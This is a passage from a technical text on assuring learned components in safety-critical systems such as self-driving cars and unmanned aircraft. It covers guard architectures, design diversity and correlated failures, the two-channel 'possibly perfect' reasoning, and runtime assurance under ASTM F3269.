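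A perfectly verified action guard that used the same local model could have let the car drive on and still met its specification. The guard would have simulated the car's path and looked for objects whose paths crossed it, but the local model had no path for the pedestrian. A more cautious guard could have braked for anything with an unclear path, but it would also have braked for many harmless objects.

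The crash is better evidence for the dependence problem than for opacity. Engineers can read and analyse a priority scheme, so a careful review might have found the flaw without anyone understanding the classifiers. Bloomfield and Rushby call this method of combining sensors particularly poor and say that developers now use better ones, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

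### Three cases

The opacity argument does not apply to every learned component. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have few inputs and a reference for the right answers, and available tools can prove useful properties of them. An ACAS Xu network that nobody has checked is therefore unassured rather than unassurable. It could become unassurable if it relied on a learned camera system for the intruder's position, because even a flawless proof about the network would hold only for positions that the camera system reported correctly.

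The pedestrian detector is the main example for the opacity argument. Its developers may be able to use testing to support a claim of a modest failure rate, but neither proof nor interpretability can currently support a strong claim.

A language model that advises the operators of a chemical plant is even harder to assure. Hazard analysis is possible because the job is specific, and recommending the wrong valve is an obvious hazard. But the operators can type in anything, and nobody can specify the right answer to every question. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that language models are "model-free", meaning they produce text by statistical association without an explicit model of the world. This claim is more contentious, and they concede that implicit models may emerge in training. The opacity argument does not depend on this claim, because an implicit model that nobody can inspect is no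 more useful for assurance than having no model.

Fixing faults as they appear may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that both fail about once in a million demands. One has 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million demands, and the other has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developers will have seen practically all its faults and can repair them. The second system's developers will have seen about 1 per cent of its faults, so even perfect repairs would barely change its failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system.

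Guardrails inside the language model would rely on whatever representation of the plant the model has, much as the action guard relies on the car's local model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this arrangement worse than the car's, because it is hard to argue that internal guardrails are independent of the model they restrain.

The operators could act as the guard, but only if they read the instruments directly, because operators who rely on the language model's summary share its mistakes. Operators can also misjudge a fault even when the instruments are correct. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, which killed 47 people, the pilots of a Boeing 737-400 saw smoke and shut down the wrong engine because they were used to an earlier version of the aircraft with a different ventilation layout. Several instruments had correctly indicated the other engine.

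A better option is to have the language model write its advice as a procedure that a conventional simulator can check before anyone acts on it. If the simulator were assured and took the state of the plant from the instruments, it would not matter how the model arrived at the procedure. A procedure that passed the check could be safe to follow even though the language model remained unassurable.

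### How permanent the label is

Bloomfield and Rushby allow that new methods might make most learned components assurable. They are more pessimistic about language models, whose flaws they call "unfixable" unless developers can build assurable models of the world into them or into external guards.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the mathematics. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But this result concerns the worst case. Their own method, Reluplex, could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and engineers can train networks to be easier to verify.

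The lack of a specification may be a longer-lasting problem, because more computing power will not produce a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. But engineers may not always need one. A guard that only has to avoid hitting things can treat a pedestrian, a cyclist and a fallen tree alike, and "something solid is ahead" is much easier to specify than "a pedestrian is about to cross". Bloomfield and Rushby call assured perception a neglected topic and suggest that researchers aim for local models that are accurate only to the level of detail a modest guard needs. If researchers succeed, a verified action guard that is unassurable today could become assurable without any change to its code.

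## Weak assurance from diverse components

Until someone finds a way to assure learned perception, engineers can try to improve the guard's local model by building it from two perception systems instead of one. The second system might use lidar instead of cameras, or a different kind of network trained on different images. Neither system has a justified failure rate, but if their weaknesses differ, they should seldom miss the same pedestrian, and engineers might be able to make a modest claim about the pair in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a local model weakly assured.

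The optimistic version of the argument multiplies the failure rates. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Bloomfield and Rushby give this calculation but call it simplistic, because nobody has a feasible way to validate independence or a strong reason to assume it.

### Separate models or a shared one

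Four of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight diagrams include diverse perception. Two of these, architectures 5 and 6, have no backup guard, but Bloomfield and Rushby label them differently. In architecture 5, each perception system builds its own local model. The learned action component plans with one model, and the action guard checks the plan against the other. They call this design unassurable and no better than one with a single perception system, because nothing compares the two models. In architecture 6, both perception systems contribute to one local model, which the action component and the guard share. They call the local model, the guard and the whole architecture weakly assured.

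This difference is hard to justify for a missed pedestrian. In architecture 5, if the first perception system misses her, the car plans to drive through the place where she is standing. The guard blocks that plan if the second system has seen her, so the car hits her only if both systems miss her. The guard in effect makes the missing comparison, although it compares a plan with a model rather than two models with each other.

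Architecture 6 gives the same protection only if the shared model includes everything that either system reports. If it included only what both report, a miss by either system would leave the pedestrian out of the model, and the miss rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice that of one system alone. Including everything also increases false alarms. Two systems that each report a nonexistent obstacle once in 100 hours would together stop the car about once every 50 hours. The program that combines the reports can also have faults, as the Uber crash showed.

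With only two systems, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. Bloomfield and colleagues met this problem in an experimental self-driving golf cart, which measured distances with both a lidar and a stereo camera. They trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a local model that predicts what the sensors should report next and treats a large error as a warning. If a vehicle that the car has been tracking suddenly disappears, the car would check whether an undetected object, such as a white truck against clouds, is hiding it instead of simply deleting it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this approach to justify modest confidence at most.

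Architecture 6 does have an advantage when the learned action component makes the mistake. Suppose the first perception system detects the pedestrian but the action component steers towards her anyway. In architecture 5, the guard has only the second system's model, so it will allow the manoeuvre if that system has missed her. In architecture 6, the guard also has the first system's detection. If the action component does this in one encounter in 1,000, and the second perception system misses one pedestrian in 100, architecture 5 will fail in this way about once in 100,000 encounters.

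That is a reason to prefer architecture 6, but hardly a reason to deny architecture 5 the same label. Either design can support a modest claim if engineers know how often both perception systems miss the same pedestrian, but not otherwise. Bloomfield and Rushby write that separate local models from diverse sensors should improve safety, and the difficulty they mention is false alarms.

### Easy and hard inputs

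Two components can fail together more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities implies, even if their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this effect mathematically, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their model as the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity.

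Imagine all the versions of a component that a development method might produce. Let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x, so that a high θ means a hard input. The average failure rate of a version is E[θ], the mean of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two versions developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

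The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance of θ, is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would under independence.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions produced by two different methods, with difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂. The result becomes

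P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With negative covariance, the pair performs better than it would if their failures were independent. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) emphasise in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* that separate development is not enough to produce negative covariance. The methods must involve different design choices that are logically unrelated and cause failures for different reasons.

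A small example shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is hard for a pedestrian detector. The detector misses 5 per cent of the pedestrians in hard images and 0.005 per cent of those in the rest, which gives an average miss rate of almost exactly 10⁻⁴. A second detector has the same figures. If the same images are hard for both, and the detectors fail independently within each group of images, the chance that both miss a pedestrian is

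0.001 × 0.05² + 0.999 × 0.00005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Practically all of this comes from the hard images. The table shows what happens if the detectors find different images hard.

| Hard images that the two detectors share | Chance that both miss | Compared with 10⁻⁸ under independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 250 times higher |
| One in ten | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 26 times higher |
| None | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | a quarter lower |

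Even in the first row, the pair misses one-fortieth as many pedestrians as a single detector would. Diversity can therefore be well worth having even when the claim of independence is badly wrong.

Engineers rarely know which row applies to their system. If they know nothing about the overlap, they have to allow for a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁴, because the second detector might miss exactly the same pedestrians as the first. Bishop and Strigini, in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, examine the intermediate case, where engineers know something about how difficulty varies and want the worst joint failure rate consistent with that knowledge.

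### Experiments with ordinary software

Using diverse versions became popular in conventional software as N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, and later analysis traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

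Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, objected that a better development process could restore independence. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a conjecture that needed evidence.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Different combinations of coding tools, language models and programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same 200-test screen. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages didn't help much. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the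 smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The gain looks smaller when one very bad program is excluded. Its 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average, which would be about 173 without it. Voting removed that program's mistakes but not the one that many programs shared. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each. The experiment also tested programs written by AI, whose code can be read and tested against a full specification, so it provides little direct evidence about learned perception.

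Bloomfield and colleagues estimate, from Knight's data and a programming competition with thousands of entrants, that a diverse pair fails on average ten to a hundred times less often than a single program. Two components at 10⁻⁴ would then reach 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ together, well short of the 10⁻⁸ expected if they failed independently. A particular pair, however, could gain almost nothing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly conclude in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that diversity clearly tends to help but that it is difficult to work out how reliable any one diverse system is.

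### Experiments with learned models

Rosales and colleagues trained 14 image classifiers with various architectures and tested all 364 possible groups of three on ordinary photographs. With majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member, so engineers cannot assume that adding networks makes a system safer. This does not prove that the classifiers made the same mistakes, since two mediocre networks can outvote a good one.

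Their tests on damaged images are more informative about difficulty. When they drew lines across the photographs, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 76 to 35 per cent, while that of a transformer of similar size fell only from 81 to 55 per cent. The architecture therefore noticeably affects how hard an image is. But both networks lost a lot of accuracy, so the covariance between them in the model above is probably still positive.

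Researchers have measured shared mistakes more directly in language models, and the results are discouraging:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one pair of models, from different companies and with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.
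- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

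In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions, or about one in 60. If each model had got only half the questions right but they had failed independently, all 15 would have been wrong on about one in 33,000.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a camera and a lidar. Language models learn from much the same text, whereas darkness that blinds a camera does not affect a lidar, which supplies its own light. The figures are more relevant to two camera systems. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial correlations between models' errors, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large, pre-trained network that developers adapt to their own task). Camera systems from two suppliers may therefore be less diverse than a carmaker expects if both suppliers start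 from the same public driving images. Even a camera and a lidar system could learn the same mistakes if one automatic program labelled the training data for both.

Diversity can also decline over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this for conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions' weaknesses more similar. Bloomfield and colleagues found a related effect in a network that detects attacks on computer systems. Retraining raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but of the 170,603 test cases, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If a camera network had been detecting objects that the lidar missed, retraining could make it miss some of them too, even while improving its average score. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a vehicle.

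### The Cruise accident

Some situations are so unusual that every perception system may fail on them. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a self-driving Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the accident probably contributed.

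They ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They would expect the training data to include other objects in that position, such as traffic cones, so the perception system would have to generalise from a cone to a person. A second perception system would face the same problem and might have the same blind spot, since a person under a car can be out of view of both cameras and lidars.

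Such cases set a lower bound on the joint failure rate. If one encounter in a million defeats every available system, the joint rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁶, no matter how many systems the car has or how rarely each fails otherwise. Nobody can estimate that bound from one accident, but Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that difficult situations have a "fat tail", meaning that new ones keep appearing about as fast as developers deal with the old ones.

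### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases a far stronger claim on diversity. It has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and it calls the combination "True Redundancy". The company argues that if each system goes 10,000 hours between serious failures, the two together will go 100 million hours. It could then test each system separately for a practical length of time instead of testing the pair for hundreds of millions of hours.

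This calculation treats each hour as a trial in which each system has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the calculation is cautious, because two brief failures in the same hour will seldom overlap. But if one in 100 of the camera system's failures coincides with a failure of the other system, the joint rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, 100 times the claimed rate.

Testing the systems separately cannot rule that out, since separate tests don't measure how often the systems fail together. Butler and Finelli, writing about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue more generally that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a joint failure rate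 of 10⁻⁸ per hour directly would take 300 million hours without a joint failure, which is the testing that the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

Mobileye's published reasoning offers a partial answer because it doesn't need exact independence, only a limit on how many times higher the joint failure rate is than the product of the two separate rates. Cameras, radars and lidars work on different physical principles, which is a good reason to expect a lower limit than for two camera networks, but someone still has to justify the number. A limit of 100 would give the weaker claim of a joint rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which Mobileye or a regulator could check by testing a large fleet.

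### Evidence for the label

In their diagram, Bloomfield and Rushby require only "a diversity argument" for a pair of perception systems to be weakly assured, and they do not say what evidence would suffice. They note that engineers can validate modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that the systems are not independent. In practice, the best evidence is a count of joint failures, because it requires no assumption about independence.

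Suppose engineers test a camera system and a lidar system together on 30,000 independent encounters with pedestrians, chosen to reflect real driving. Each system misses 300 pedestrians, or one in 100. If their failures were independent, both systems would miss the same pedestrian in about three encounters, but the engineers find 20. The failures are clearly correlated, yet the joint miss rate is only one in 1,500, with a 95 per cent upper limit just under 10⁻³. The pair therefore meets the figure Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance, even though neither system comes close to it alone.

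The engineers should report this joint rate because relative measures can be misleading. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes "redundancy effectiveness", which is the reliability gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. If engineers applied the same idea to the pair of detectors for which all the same images are hard, the pair would score over 97 per cent, even though its joint miss rate would be 250 times the rate expected under independence.

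A count of joint failures covers only the kinds of situation tested. For other situations, different sensors, training data, network designs and labelling methods give an assessor some reason to believe that the systems will not share a weakness the test missed. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, and a testing team separate from the developers. The safety case should include an explanation of which shared failure each difference is meant to prevent, because different programming tools, for example, will not help if neither sensor can detect a pedestrian.

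The claim must also be limited to what the evidence supports. The 30,000 encounters would support a claimed joint miss rate of 10⁻³ per pedestrian for these two versions, in the conditions tested, when the car reacts to a report from either system. They would not support a claim about false alarms, and the engineers would have to repeat the joint test after retraining either system. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would take at least 3 million encounters. Even 10⁻³ per pedestrian means frequent misses in city traffic, so a weakly assured local model cannot be the car's final safeguard.

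## Assured systems built around unassured components

A system can be assured even if its learned components are not, as long as its final safeguard works without them. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" when an assured guard that uses no machine learning, for either perception or action, can check and enforce the system's safety. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a defined block of airspace.

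### A geofenced aircraft

A learned autopilot flies the aircraft. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and if the aircraft is about to cross the geofence, a conventional guidance system takes over and turns it back. These conventional systems use only the aircraft's position, its velocity and a map of the boundary. The autopilot could misread every camera image without corrupting that information.

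The guard has to act while the aircraft is still some distance from the boundary. Suppose the aircraft flies straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second, the guard takes two seconds to react, and the aircraft then turns at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The aircraft covers 40 metres before the turn begins and another 71 metres towards the boundary during the turn, so the guard has to start reacting when the aircraft is at least 111 metres inside the geofence. A tailwind of 10 metres per second adds at least 75 metres to this distance, and errors in the measured position add more.

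The safety case can then claim that the aircraft leaves the geofence no more often than a stated rate, in winds up to a stated limit. The rate has to allow for failures of the navigation, guidance and flight controls. If the autopilot and the guard share one satellite receiver, for example, a receiver error can give both the same false position.

This claim does not cover hazards inside the geofence. The aircraft could still hit another aircraft, a building or a person, or lose power and fall. Engineers have to deal with these hazards separately, perhaps by choosing airspace with no other traffic over unpopulated land. They also have to use requirements validation to determine whether staying inside the geofence is safe, because work on the guard cannot establish this.

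Bloomfield and Rushby note that many robots can have "virtual cages" of the same kind. They also suggest changing a system's purpose so that a simple guard becomes possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception to avoid cars and pedestrians, but it can only go where the track goes.

### Layers above the backup guard

Four of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight architectures include at least one assured backup guard.

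| Architecture | Safeguards | Benefit of the added layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One backup guard | – | The backup guard has to deal with every dangerous mistake |
| 4 | Backup guard, plus an unassurable action guard that uses the learned local model | Blocks bad manoeuvres when the local model is right | The action guard cannot help if perception has missed something |
| 7 | As 4, but with two diverse perception systems, so that the local model and action guard are weakly assured | Also helps when only one perception system misses something | Both perception systems may miss the same thing |
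| 8 | As 7, but with several backup guards and an assured detector that selects one | Matches the backup guard to the conditions | The detector may select the wrong guard |

In all four architectures, the assurance comes from the backup guard, and the other layers reduce how often it has to act. Suppose a car's learned components create ten dangerous situations in a month. In six, they perceive the road correctly but plan a bad manoeuvre, and in the other four, they overlook an obstacle. In architecture 2, the backup guard must handle all ten. In architecture 4, the action guard can block the six bad manoeuvres, which leaves four. In architecture 7, the second perception system might detect three of the four overlooked obstacles, which leaves one. That obstacle may be unusually hard to detect, so the backup guard's average failure rate over all ten situations may not apply to it.

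Earlier layers can also intervene more gently. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's primary system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly at close range. A middle layer that detected the obstruction earlier could change lanes "just in case".

Nuclear power plants usually have a similar sequence of protection, built entirely with conventional software. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant starts to drift, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without shutting it down. If that fails, the shutdown system starts a safe shutdown. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its dependability goals. The limitation system helps avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

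If the control system lets the plant drift once a year and the limitation system corrects nine cases in ten, the shutdown system has to act about once a decade. Engineers making a cautious safety case can ignore the limitation system and assume a demand every year. If the shutdown system fails on one demand in 10,000, they would claim one dangerous failure in 10,000 years, and the real rate would probably be lower.

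This step is harder in a car's safety case because nobody has justified a limit on how often the learned components will create danger. But engineers can count how often the guards intervene during testing, and they can make a modest claim about that frequency without understanding the network.

### Several guards for narrow conditions

In architecture 8, each backup guard covers a micro-ODD, an operational design domain narrow enough for one simple means of detection and one response. For driving in traffic, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a forward-looading radar connected to the brakes. For highway driving, they suggest a guard that uses cameras to look further ahead, without machine learning, and adjusts the car's speed.

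A highway needs a different guard because cars need more distance to stop at high speed. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour needs about 45 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, but 180 metres if it brakes comfortably, at 2 metres per second squared. If its sensor reliably detects obstacles only within 60 metres, the car has to brake hard to stop in time.

The detector that chooses between the guards is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby label it "assured" in their diagram, but they write only that its task seems simple and that it might conceivably work without AI, or with AI "of credible trustworthiness". In their 2024 workshop paper, they thought that it would probably need machine learning. If so, architecture 8 depends on giving some assurance credit to a learned component whose mistakes could switch off the guard that the car needs. Conventional software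 could probably use a satellite position and a road map to distinguish a highway from a city street, but not a clear road from one with an accident ahead.

### A guard that may be perfect

The previous section showed that multiplying the failure rates of two components is unsafe, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a safer way to multiply probabilities when a very simple component backs up a complex one, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They call a component perfect if it contains no fault that could ever make it fail in its intended use. Engineers can never be certain that a component is perfect, but for a simple, thoroughly verified guard they may be able to estimate the probability that it is.

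Let p_A be the complex component's probability of failure on demand, and p_B the probability that the guard is imperfect. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

A perfect guard never fails, so the guard and the complex component can fail together only if the guard is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails every time the complex component does. The probability that the guard is imperfect can then be multiplied by p_A, the probability that the complex component fails on a demand, because whether the guard is perfect was settled when engineers built it. If p_A is known, learning that the guard has a fault does not change the chance that the complex component will fail on the next demand. Difficult inputs do not invalidate this argument, because a perfect guard handles every input correctly.

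For the geofenced aircraft, treat each flight as one demand. Suppose engineers can justify a figure of one flight in 1,000 on which the learned autopilot would cross the boundary. Suppose also that they would expect one in 100 guards built and verified with the same care to contain a fault that could let an aircraft out. The chance that the aircraft leaves the geofence on a given flight is then at most

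10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Several assumptions stand behind this result:

- Either component can keep the aircraft inside by itself.
- The flights are a fair sample of real use, and p_A refers to the current version of the autopilot.
- "Perfect" refers to the guard's design, so worn-out sensors and broken controls need separate figures.
- The assessor's doubts about the two components are unrelated.

The last assumption is the most fragile. The autopilot and the guard might both use a map that puts the boundary in the wrong place. To cover such cases, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C that a shared problem defeats both components:

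P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

If C is only 10⁻⁴, the limit rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Almost all of that comes from the shared problem, so engineers would lower the limit more by checking the map than by improving the autopilot.

The formula also requires a justified figure for the learned component. On the strict reading of "unassured" there is none, so p_A has to be 1 and the limit becomes 10⁻², the chance that the guard is imperfect. To reach 10⁻⁵ without any credit for the autopilot, an assessor would have to be 99.999 per cent confident that the guard was perfect. A modest claim about the autopilot, of the kind that ordinary testing can support, therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 1,000 here. This result, which one of the labels' inventors helped to prove, is a good argument for the milder reading of the labels.

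### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International describes this kind of architecture in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft and lists it as the active version. The method is generally called runtime assurance because the checking takes place while the aircraft is flying.

The unassured part can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance practices, including a neural network. Four components surround it:

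- An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
- A safety monitor watches the unassured part, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both.
- A recovery function provides an alternative command that should keep the aircraft safe.
- A switch passes on either the unassured part's command or the recovery function's, as the monitor decides.

Engineers must develop all four to the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. They also set an inner limit, which triggers the recovery function when crossed, and an outer limit, beyond which the whole arrangement counts as having failed. For the geofenced aircraft, the outer limit is the boundary and the inner limit is the line at least 111 metres inside it.

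ASTM defines coverage as the overlap between the conditions in which the monitors can detect trouble and those in which the recovery functions can deal with it:

coverage = monitor coverage ∩ recovery coverage.

If the monitor works in any wind but the recovery function can turn the aircraft in time only in winds up to 10 metres per second, the system's coverage ends at that speed. The standard requires designers to use the system only within its coverage, so somebody also has to keep the aircraft from flying in stronger winds.

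In ASTM F3269, "assured" means that sufficient evidence demonstrates an acceptable level of rigour, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want a justified limit on failures. A designer could comply with the standard without having such a limit.

The input manager also cannot compensate for errors in a learned local model. It can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees or detect a drifting sensor by comparing it with others, but a false report that the road is empty has the same valid format as a true one.

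Runtime assurance lets developers change the unassured part after certification with less need to repeat the approval. This suits learned components, which developers often retrain. But ASTM warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design of the unassured part.

### Results from flight

The standard's first worked example is a ground collision avoidance system, where the unassured component is the human pilot. Pilots have licences, but they can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system lets the pilot fly until a crash is imminent, then has an autopilot pull the aircraft up and returns control once the path is clear of terrain.

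The US Air Force has such a system, Auto GCAS, on its F-16 fighters. It relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), so its local model involves no learned perception. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the page is more recent.

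These counts are good evidence that the guard works, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times it should have acted and did not. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities, so if the claim is right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. But missing 2 per cent of these crashes is a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻² per demand, 20 times the figure for weak assurance. Much of that 2 per cent may be outside the system's coverage, but a safety case that claimed protection against all such crashes would have to include it.

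The F-16's history also shows how much false alarms matter. Engineers had previously added six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, some of the systems annoyed pilots by warning them so early that they ignored the warnings or switched the systems off. The Auto GCAS team concluded that a successful system had to be "nuisance free", which is one reason Auto GCAS waits until the last moment.

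Runtime assurance has a shorter record with learned components. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing network that learned in simulation to steer an aircraft around another. It succeeded in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, and Boeing demonstrated it on a Cessna 208 in 2021. Osipychev and colleagues consider the failure rate relatively high and write that the network needs a safety layer on top.

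Collins Aerospace built such a layer, which Cofer (2023) describes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. It predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether they will stay far enough apart, and chooses between the network's plan and one from a backup planner. Collins tested it with ordinary encounters, moving bad weather and a deliberately defective network. Cofer gives no success rates, but he reports that a mathematical analysis of Boeing's network found a fault. In some cases, the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

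The two-channel formula should not be applied to every encounter here, because in most of the network's failures the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. With a 2 per cent failure rate for the network and a one in 1,000 chance that the backup planner is imperfect, the formula would give a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, but no backup planner is perfect for encounters that start that close. The claim would have to exclude them, and engineers would need separate evidence that the aircraft detects others early enough. The layer gets their positions from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their own location, so it would not detect an aircraft without a working transmitter.

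Two other projects suggest how to test a guard. Ancel et al. (2024) tested safety functions on unmanned aircraft. These functions run independently of the unassured autopilot and can carry out a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through a pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) includes a plan to test collision avoidance and a geofence with both a scripted flight controller and a neural network. Including the scripted controller is sensible because testers can make it fly at the boundary as often as they like, while a good network may seldom go near it.

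### Emergency braking

A car on public roads cannot keep other people away, so its backup guard has to detect them. Automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate. US rules will require it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. But some existing systems use learned perception, so they cannot serve as a conventionally assured guard.

Coverage is a serious problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems prevented some rear-end collisions but gave no protection when another car came from the side at an intersection. Manufacturers built those systems to a voluntary standard that is less demanding than the new rule, so later systems may do better. They also cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, but a self-driving car may have accidents that fit none of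 them.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give the contrary view that, although accidents have many causes, a guard may not need to know the cause because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. The point about causes is fair, but it does not help at an intersection, where a guard that uses forward-facing radar may not detect the other car in time and braking may stop the car directly in the other car's path. A car with only this guard can therefore be called assured against forward collisions within stated speeds and conditions, but not for driving as a whole.

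False alarms can themselves be dangerous. A guard that brakes unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours would do so twice a day across a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 20 hours a day. If one in 100 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision, the guard causes 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour of driving, however well it prevents others. Engineers can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss more real obstacles. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

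The car's other systems also have to allow for the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a primary system that correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe but has to choose a worse one because the first would trigger the emergency brake. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together, which makes it harder to argue that they are independent.

Finally, the guard needs a safe state to bring the car to, and stopping is not always safe. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and a car that stops in front of a fire engine can do harm without hitting anything. Even a nuclear shutdown can be complex and need expert operators after the automatic part, as at Fukushima. An aircraft cannot stop in midair. The geofence guard can turn it back and have it circle, but something has to land it before the battery runs out. If only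 the learned autopilot can do that, the aircraft's final safeguard again depends on an unassured component.

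## Standards that grade by technology and use

Engineers who build such a guarded system usually also have to satisfy a standard, and the main standards for industrial machines and cars do not use Bloomfield and Rushby's labels. The closest thing to a set of grades for learned components is in TR 5469, a technical report that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

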